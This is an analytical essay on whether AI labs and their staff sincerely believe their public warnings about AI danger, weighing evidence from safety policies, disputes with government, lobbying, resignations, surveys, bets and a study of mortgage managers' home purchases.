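A promise is credible if breaking it would cost the lab more than it could gain. Suppose a lab has promised to stop training if its models become too dangerous, and breaking that promise would cost it $2 billion in lost trust. The lab will keep its word if stopping would cost $500 million, but probably not if stopping would cost $50 billion. Models become more valuable as they become more capable, so a promise enforced only by reputation is likely to fail when the danger is greatest.

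In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models reached certain levels of ability before it had suitable safeguards. It withdrew this unilateral commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors continued. The revised policy requires regular public reports on risk. According to Time, the policy also commits Anthropic to delaying development if its leaders think both that the company is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

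Kaplan's explanation matches Anthropic's older argument for keeping a careful lab at the frontier, so it may be sincere. But Anthropic made the promise in 2023 knowing it had competitors. It was praised for the promise while a pause was a distant possibility, then withdrew it as its models approached the relevant thresholds, as a strategic company would have done.

Withdrawing the promise seems to have done Anthropic little commercial harm. Its revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second, according to Parekh's review. Critics still held the decision against the company in November, but the commercial penalty was apparently too small to make the promise binding.

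The replacement depends on two judgments that Anthropic's own leaders make. Amodei boasted in June about the company's lead and warned in September about AI agents, so a reader could conclude that both conditions for a delay had been met. But the promise leaves enough room for interpretation to be easy to keep, since the company could reply that its lead had shrunk by September or that its own current models were not the source of the danger.

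Anthropic announced in November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but this did not stop any training because the company no longer had a unilateral commitment to pause. The announcement is therefore weaker evidence that Anthropic is willing to make sacrifices, but it may also be more honest. A lab that must halt its most valuable work when it crosses a threshold has a strong incentive to find that it is still just below it. Removing the requirement to halt removes that incentive. It is hard for one policy both to commit a lab to sacrifices and to produce reliable information about danger unless someone else does the measuring, which is one reason outside evaluators such as METR matter.

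OpenAI's promises have similar exceptions. Since April 2025 its safety policy has allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI wrote the exception in advance, so using it would not break a promise. An honest exception like this is better than a strict rule that the company later drops, but listeners know from the start that the commitment depends on what rivals do.

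A company can make promises more durable by writing them into its legal structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against those of people its conduct affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally elects a majority of Anthropic's directors. However, the founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Delaware law lets only shareholders sue over the public-benefit duty, so people harmed by an AI accident could not sue to enforce it. The structure would protect leaders from some shareholder lawsuits if they chose safety over profit, but it would not require them to do so.

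### Standing up to the government

Sometimes a government or competitor harms a lab because of the lab's position. What this shows about the lab's beliefs depends on whether it expected the harm. Anthropic suffered serious harm in two disputes with the US government in 2026, but it clearly knew the consequences beforehand in only one of them.

In February the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for every lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon threatened to end a contract worth up to $200 million and to label the company a supply-chain risk, which would keep other military contractors from using its models in their defense work. Amodei publicly acknowledged the threats and still refused. The government carried them out, and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which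 it said included similar limits. Anthropic told a court that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue that year.

In August a federal court in California ruled that one version of the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another version, made under a different law. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear that case.

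Few actions by any AI lab fit the definition of a costly signal so well. Suppose a company with a sincere objection had a 0.7 probability of holding out under those threats, and one that had adopted the limits for show had a 0.1 probability. The likelihood ratio is 7, which raises a 50 percent estimate of sincerity to 88 percent. The refusal also had benefits. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US app store that weekend, and many AI researchers admired the decision. But the sudden popularity would have been hard to predict, and a company interested only in money would more likely have compromised because that was safer.

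However, the refusal shows only that Anthropic's leaders objected strongly to two military uses. Someone could share those objections while thinking that AI will never threaten humanity, and someone who fears rogue AI might not object to surveillance. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026, so Anthropic was defending what remained of a broader restriction.

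The June ban on foreign use of Anthropic's newest models also hurt the company, and Ars Technica reported that some technologists blamed the company's own warnings for it. But Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to the public, which it probably wouldn't have done if it expected to withdraw the model within days. If Anthropic didn't foresee the ban, the harm it suffered doesn't show that its warnings were sincere.

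After the quarrel with the Pentagon, the company's leaders at least knew that this administration was willing to punish the company. Suppose that in April they saw a 5 percent chance that their warnings would lead to restrictions costing $4 billion. The expected cost was then $200 million, and good publicity for a new model could easily have been worth more. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, after the ban, so that call is better evidence that he believed what he said.

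Labs that play down the danger have rarely faced a comparable test, because the administration has mostly agreed with them. A lab that kept saying AI was safe while a hostile government threatened its contracts would deserve the same credit for sincerity.

### Lobbying

Labs say publicly which laws they favor, and they also spend money to influence legislation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes most state regulation of AI, had raised about $125 million by early 2026, including $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. The couple gave their own money, but it funded a campaign against state rules while OpenAI was publicly calling for safety standards. Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025 and set up its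 own committees to support state politicians who favor light regulation, which its leaders also advocate publicly.

These sums show that the donors care about the outcome. They don't show whether the donors acted from fear or self-interest, because critics say each donation also served the donor's business. The sums are also small for companies of this size. Anthropic's $20 million was about five hours of revenue at its average rate in the first half of 2026.

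A lab's private policy requests can reveal more about its beliefs than its spending does. In October someone leaked a bill that Anthropic had drafted and shared with a few congressional offices. Anthropic had said publicly, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that transparency was no longer enough and that governments needed "to play a more substantial role." The draft would have given the government a limited new power. The Commerce Department could have asked a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, relying on an independent evaluator's assessment. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, including several that Anthropic had supported.

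*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces, with objections, a statement defending the draft by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying. Cimino said that the risk thresholds came from California law, that some members of Congress would not support a bill that left state and federal regulation unconstrained, and that Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to include. He agreed that parts of the draft needed improvement and promised clearer protection for state powers. Mowshowitz argued that a court case is too slow when a mistake may be impossible to undo, and that Anthropic seemed to be putting its business interests first. He added that the government might have to rely on whatever an evaluator chosen by the lab saw.

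The draft looks more like the work of an ordinary lobbying office trying to get a bill passed than like what either of the usual theories about Anthropic would predict. A company using fear to cripple its competitors would have asked for harsher rules, such as limits on open models or a license that only large labs could obtain. A company whose leaders expected a disaster within a year might have asked for a faster way to stop one. The people who wrote the draft may have been less alarmed than Amodei or more realistic about Congress.

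The same gap may exist at other labs. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to create their own safety standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. The body could set common rules sooner than Congress would, or it could give legislators a reason not to act. If a bill proposes to put the body under government control, the companies' lobbyists will have to take a position, and opposing the bill would be hard to reconcile with the company leaders' public requests for regulation.

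## What individuals say and do when the incentives differ

A company's budgets and lobbying positions reflect both the beliefs of many people and the company's interests. Individuals' decisions about their own money and careers may show more clearly what they believe. Three economists used this idea to test whether Wall Street had foreseen the housing crash that began in 2007.

### What mortgage managers did with their own homes

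Before the 2008 crash, banks bundled mortgages into securities and sold them to investors. Critics later accused people in this business of knowing that house prices would collapse. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested the accusation by looking at the homes these people bought and sold for themselves. A home is a large part of most families' wealth, so anyone who expected a crash had good reason not to buy another home, whatever they told clients.

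The economists took 400 midlevel managers, mostly vice presidents and managing directors, from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference in early 2006. They compared these managers with 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not specialize in real estate. The analysts worked for similar firms, where pay was also rising, and the lawyers were close to the managers in age and worked in the same places. Public records showed what each person had bought and sold between 2000 and 2010.

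Managers who foresaw the crash should have sold homes between 2004 and 2006, or at least avoided buying second homes or moving to more expensive ones. In 2005, the managers made about 12 such purchases per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers, though the difference from the lawyers could have been chance. They also sold homes less often than the analysts in each of the three years. Measured against keeping the homes they owned in 2000, the managers' trades did 2.7 percentage points worse than the analysts'. Managers who sold mortgage securities did 6 points worse than those who bought them, although the sellers were the ones critics most suspected of knowing the truth.

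Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* objects that people who were certain of a crash bought houses too. John Paulson, who famously bet against the housing market, paid nearly $15 million for a Manhattan townhouse in 2004 and $12.8 million for a house in Southampton in 2006. Steve Eisman, who also bet on the crash, bought a Park Avenue apartment for nearly $7 million eight months before Lehman Brothers failed, and later sold it for just over $5 million. People buy homes to live in and to show off, so buying one is weak evidence of what the buyer expects the market to do.

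The objection is strong against inferring one person's beliefs from one house, but weaker against a comparison of groups, because analysts and lawyers also like big houses, and managers who expected a crash should have bought fewer than they did. Paulson could also easily afford to lose money on a townhouse, which a midlevel manager could not. But Cheng and colleagues could not see the managers' other investments, so some managers may have hedged by betting against housing stocks.

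People whose pay rewarded optimism about housing therefore seem to have been sincerely optimistic. The study can't show whether their jobs made them optimistic or whether optimists chose those jobs. It also measured only their beliefs about house prices in general. In emails that surfaced in lawsuits after the crash, people who put together mortgage securities called them garbage. A manager could sincerely expect house prices to keep rising while knowing that a particular security was bad. Similarly, an AI executive could believe what they say about AI in general but not what they say about a particular safety result.

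### Alexander's case that the warnings are sincere

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, made the most direct argument that AI labs mean what they say about danger. Critics usually explain the labs' warnings as advertising, distraction from present harms or regulatory capture. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026), Alexander calls all three theories "clearly false".

Alexander's first reason is that experts who don't work for big AI companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics. By his account, over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 72 percent wanted safety research to get higher priority. He also points to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with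 Yann LeCun for work on deep learning. Both began campaigning about the danger in 2023. Alexander writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton had worked at Google until he quit to speak freely.

Earlier results from the same series of surveys suggest slightly less worry. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The median answer was 5 percent on most versions and 10 percent on one, according to the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which runs the surveys. If over half of researchers chose 10 percent or more in 2024, either worry had grown or Alexander's figure comes from a version of the question that produces higher answers.

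Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the 2023 results, and only 15 percent of the researchers invited had taken part. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress," though, so people worried about extinction had no special reason to accept. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of very advanced AI also gave a median of 5 percent, so the result doesn't depend on a few committed activists. But people who have barely considered a question may not have a firm belief about it, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety.

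These surveys are good evidence that the labs did not invent the worry, but weaker evidence that outsiders are as worried as the labs. AI Impacts found medians of at least 5 percent in both industry and academia, but "industry" includes many companies that don't build the most advanced models.

Outside experts also seem to expect slower progress than lab leaders do. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of its experts' forecasts fell far short of lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026, as Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" On that question, at least, the people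 who expected fast progress were not exaggerating. They may also have known more, since labs see new models before anyone else.

### What Amodei said before he had a company

Alexander's second reason is that lab leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. His main example is Dario Amodei. A transcript dated October 27, 2013, records Amodei, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others discussing how to reduce the danger from superintelligent AI. Amodei did not work in the technology industry then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. Taking part in the discussion shows that he was interested in the danger, but it doesn't show how likely he thought it was.

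In 2017, Amodei, then an OpenAI employee, said on a podcast that he worked mainly on safety and feared an arms race in which companies would neglect it. He hoped they could cooperate instead. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that a coalition of labs might eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. The plan resembles what Amodei proposed in September 2026, so it is hard to argue that he invented his position to help sell Anthropic's shares.

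Alexander's third reason is that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb." Events in 2026 partly support this. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes the labs as in "full panic" over public hostility to AI even before Anthropic's staff issued a wave of warnings in September. The labs' worst fear was that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI. Within two days of the warnings, Senator Ted Cruz, who usually advocates beating China in the AI race, was calling for guardrails. A company that wanted only light regulation and more customers would have chosen a less risky way to advertise.

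### Why sincere worry doesn't settle the matter

Alexander's argument works well against the claim that lab leaders secretly think AI is harmless, but it doesn't show that their interpretation of each new safety result is sincere. Someone who has feared AI since 2013 may have an extra reason to exaggerate, because a little exaggeration seems justified if it helps prevent a disaster.

Suppose we know that a leader is worried about AI in general. If she thought a new result was important, she would call it a turning point with probability 0.9. If she thought it was minor, she would still do so with probability 0.5, because the attention could help her cause. Her statement raises our estimate that she thinks the result is important from 50 percent to only 64 percent, even though we never doubted that her general worry was sincere.

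A long record of worry can also make a warning less informative about the result. Alexander describes Amodei at OpenAI as anxious to the point of paranoia and constantly insisting that its work was too dangerous to release. Someone like that may be sincere when he warns about a new model, but he would probably have warned about a less dangerous one too.

Outsiders have incentives too. People who run nonprofits that warn about AI need donations, and alarming predictions attract attention. But *Akash's Shortform* argues that many people in AI safety hope to work for a lab one day and believe that criticizing labs would ruin their chances. Labs and a few sympathetic donors also control much of the field's money. If this is right, outsiders may be free to say that AI is dangerous but reluctant to say that a particular lab has misrepresented a result.

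The same standard applies to LeCun. Alexander notes that LeCun now runs a $3 billion AI company and isn't worried, which hints at a motive. But LeCun held this view long before he had that company. In 2019, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American that intelligent machines would have no natural drive to dominate people. Meta released its first Llama model four years later, so its interest in open models can't explain the article. However, LeCun already worked for Meta in 2019, so his record, unlike Amodei's, doesn't go back to a time before he had a stake in AI.

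LeCun kept his view when he left Meta, just as Amodei kept his when he left OpenAI. This suggests that neither man simply adopts his employer's position, although each man's new company also benefited from his view. LeCun's consistency makes it likely that he sincerely doubts AI will threaten humanity, but it doesn't show that he had weighed the evidence in Anthropic's espionage report before he called such studies "dubious."

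### People who gave up money

A resignation can be better evidence than a statement if the person loses something by leaving. When Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. Alexander reports that refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. OpenAI later said it would not take back former employees' vested shares, but Kokotajlo could not count on that when he refused. He now runs a nonprofit that warns about AI.

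Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after four months there. Employees have to stay for six months before any of their shares vest, so he left with none. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. He still has shares in OpenAI, where he worked before, which could give him a reason to damage its rival, but he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and said he was leaving the industry.

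Few sincerely worried people would leave two months before a large payment. Suppose 2 percent of them would, compared with 0.2 percent of people who weren't worried but had another reason to go, such as disliking the job or wanting to be famous. The likelihood ratio is then 10, so a departure would raise a 50 percent estimate that the person was sincerely worried to 91 percent.

Other researchers gave up less by leaving. Axios notes that those who had earlier resigned over safety, particularly from Google, left after years of work, when their shares had presumably vested. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI and founded a rival lab, and Jan Leike joined Anthropic within weeks. Both may have been sincere, but someone who moves to another well-paid job in the same industry gives up little.

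Coxon also described what others at the labs believed. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt and wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he is right, they are publicly understating the danger they see, not exaggerating it as the labs' critics allege.

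He is only one witness, and people in a worried workplace may exaggerate their fears to fit in. But he also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of competitors, which didn't help his case. He did think "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped staff justify pushing ahead, which sounds more like self-persuasion than lying.

### People who stayed

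Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon the next day. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He put the chance of this at more than 10 percent within a decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for controlling superintelligent AI and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

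Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan is better evidence of what he believed than his estimate of the danger. Amodei had already given a similar estimate, so an Anthropic employee could safely repeat it. The admission was riskier, because Anthropic was about to sell shares and advertises itself as the careful lab.

Other current employees spoke up that week. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that two more Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported Coxon's account. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, which he called "ridiculously high," according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. His statement and one from Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to start a safety nonprofit, help show that the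 worry extends beyond Anthropic. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term."

These statements are not independent. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, and agreeing with it was easier than being the first to say it. Lichtenberg compares this to an "availability cascade," in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. Leike's similar post in 2024 got 6.1 million views, but a larger audience doesn't make Coxon more credible.

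More than a thousand lab employees had already signed an open letter on July 28. It asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signers the next day, and Willison (2026) later reported 1,324. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several of Anthropic's founders.

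OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so their employees did not defy anyone by signing it. It also asked for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown that would have reduced the value of their shares. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that staff at Meta signed too. Their signatures are more informative because Meta's leaders favor light regulation. We can't infer much from the employees who didn't sign, since some may have disagreed, some may have wanted a stronger letter, and others may never have read it.

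### Why leavers and stayers differ

Resignations give a distorted picture of what lab employees believe. Suppose that 100 people leave a lab in a year, four because they fear what it is building and 96 for ordinary reasons such as family or a better offer. If only the four explain publicly why they left, people who follow the news will think that employees leave AI labs out of fear. Employees who think the danger is exaggerated have little reason to resign in protest, so the public rarely hears from them.

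Looking only at the people who stay has the opposite bias and understates concern, because some of the most worried have left. Many who remain also own shares that could make them rich, and they have to justify staying to themselves. Both give them a reason to believe that the danger is manageable or that their own work reduces it.

Whether someone stays at an AI lab or leaves is a poor measure of how much they fear AI. Coxon and Hubinger both thought AI could kill everyone, but they disagreed about whether working at a lab makes that less likely. Coxon, who left, thought competition would push even careful labs into cutting corners, while Hubinger, who stayed, thought Anthropic was doing its best in a bad situation.

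Coxon and Hubinger's agreement about the danger is useful evidence because their interests differed. Coxon no longer had a job or shares to protect at Anthropic, while Hubinger still worked there. But both had chosen to join a company known for worrying about AI, so their agreement is better evidence of what Anthropic's staff believe than of what AI researchers in general believe.

### Confidential surveys and forecasting panels

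A confidential survey can reach people who neither resign nor post on social media. It also removes the main reasons to slant an answer, because no employer, customer or reporter can see who gave it. But if Anthropic's staff know that newspapers will report their average answer, they may still exaggerate to help their company or their cause. Anonymity also can't correct for people having persuaded themselves of what they say.

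A survey's result depends more on who takes part than on how many do. On one version of the 2023 question, AI researchers gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean was higher because a minority gave very large numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked a similar question of an audience at Harvard, and the median answer was between 40 and 60 percent. People who choose to attend a talk about extinction are unlikely to be typical. Changes in the wording and AI's progress between the surveys may also explain part of the difference.

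Asking researchers about policy is a poor way to learn how dangerous they think AI is. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced models. A researcher could favor a slowdown because of job losses, or could fear extinction and still oppose a slowdown that would let a rival country catch up.

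*"Existential risk from AI" survey results* is the nearest thing to a survey that compares labs, but it is old and covers only 44 people who worked on long-term AI risk. Respondents could state their employer, and some chose OpenAI, but nobody chose DeepMind. The median answers to its two questions about the risk were 20 and 30 percent. With so few respondents, one or two extra replies from a lab could have greatly changed that lab's average, and people at a small lab might reasonably have feared that colleagues would recognize their answers.

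Forecasting panels also question the same people repeatedly about events that will or won't happen by a given date, so researchers can see who changes their mind after a safety result and whose forecasts prove accurate. Murphy and colleagues collected 1.7 million words of explanation from their panel along with the forecasts. They found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. Two labs that seem to disagree may therefore hold overlapping views that their spokespeople state too confidently.

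### Why bets on catastrophe pay badly

Bets give people a financial reason to report what they believe. But an ordinary bet on human extinction is pointless for someone who expects it, because she can't collect if she is right and has to pay if she is wrong.

One solution is to pay the worried person first, in effect as a loan they expect never to repay. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to return $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030.

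Such a loan reveals surprisingly little. Suppose a worried researcher sees a 20 percent chance of extinction within ten years, and safe investments pay 4 percent a year. She borrows $1,000. At 4 percent interest she would owe $1,480 after ten years, but she thinks there is only an 80 percent chance that she will have to pay. She should therefore accept a debt of up to:

$1,480 / 0.8 = $1,850

That corresponds to interest of 6.3 percent a year. A researcher who saw a 10 percent chance would accept 5.1 percent, and one who saw no danger would accept 4 percent. Expecting a one-in-five chance of extinction rather than none thus raises the acceptable rate by only 2.3 percentage points. Lenders often add more than that to cover the ordinary risk that a borrower won't repay, and people who want money now will accept higher rates whatever they think of AI.

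The same reasoning limits what we can learn from the personal finances of lab employees. A mortgage manager who foresaw the crash could have sold a house and kept the cash, but an AI researcher who fears extinction has nowhere safe to put her money. Owning shares in an AI lab doesn't show that she is unworried, because the shares may make her rich if things go well, and she loses nothing by holding them if everyone dies. Saving for retirement doesn't show it either, because someone who thinks extinction is 20 percent likely still sees an 80 percent chance of avoiding it.

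Bets work better on smaller events that both sides consider relevant, such as whether an AI agent will cause $1 billion of damage within two years. The winner could still collect after an event of that size. But lab employees may know about unreleased models or undisclosed incidents, so outsiders have good reason not to bet against them, and the labs would probably object to employees profiting from confidential information.

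### What a survey across labs would have to ask

An anonymous survey could test much of this by asking staff at several labs about one specific safety result, soon after publication and before their companies settle on a public position. A general question about whether AI is dangerous wouldn't test it, because people can agree on that and still disagree about what a particular experiment shows. The table lists the most useful questions.

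| Question | Why it helps |
|---|---|
| Have you read the paper, a summary, or only news reports? | Separates considered beliefs from guesses |
| How likely did you think the danger was before the result, and how likely do you think it is now? | Separates different priors from different readings |
| How likely was this result if the model is dangerous, and if it is safe? | Shows whether people disagree about what the test measures |
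| Will the behavior cause serious harm outside a test within a year? | Gives a forecast that researchers can later check |
| Does your lab's public statement make the result sound more or less dangerous than you think it is? | Measures the slant directly |
| What did you think about AI risk before you joined, and do you own shares? | Helps to separate selection from self-persuasion |

Some employees won't trust a promise of anonymity, especially when asked about their own lab's statements. To protect them, researchers can have each person toss a coin in private, answer truthfully if it lands heads, and answer "yes" regardless if it lands tails. Nobody else can then tell whether a particular "yes" was a truthful answer. Suppose the question is whether the lab has exaggerated a result, and 60 percent answer "yes." About 50 points come from people who got tails. The other 10 points come from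 the half who answered truthfully, so the real share is about 10 / 50, or 20 percent. The coin tosses make this estimate less precise. With 400 respondents, the margin of error would be about 10 points, compared with 4 points if everyone answered a direct question honestly.

Take again two labs that publicly rate the danger shown by a result at 70 and 30 out of 100. If their staffs privately give averages of 52 and 48, differences in what the staffs believe can't explain most of the public gap. If the staffs give 68 and 32, the labs' statements closely match what their employees think, but those employees may have arrived with different views or acquired them at work. Anything they wrote before joining would be better evidence of this than their memories, because people tend to remember having always held their present opinions.

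The survey would still provide little information about the handful of executives who decide what a lab says in public. They are too few for an anonymous average to mean much, and their answers would be the easiest to recognize.
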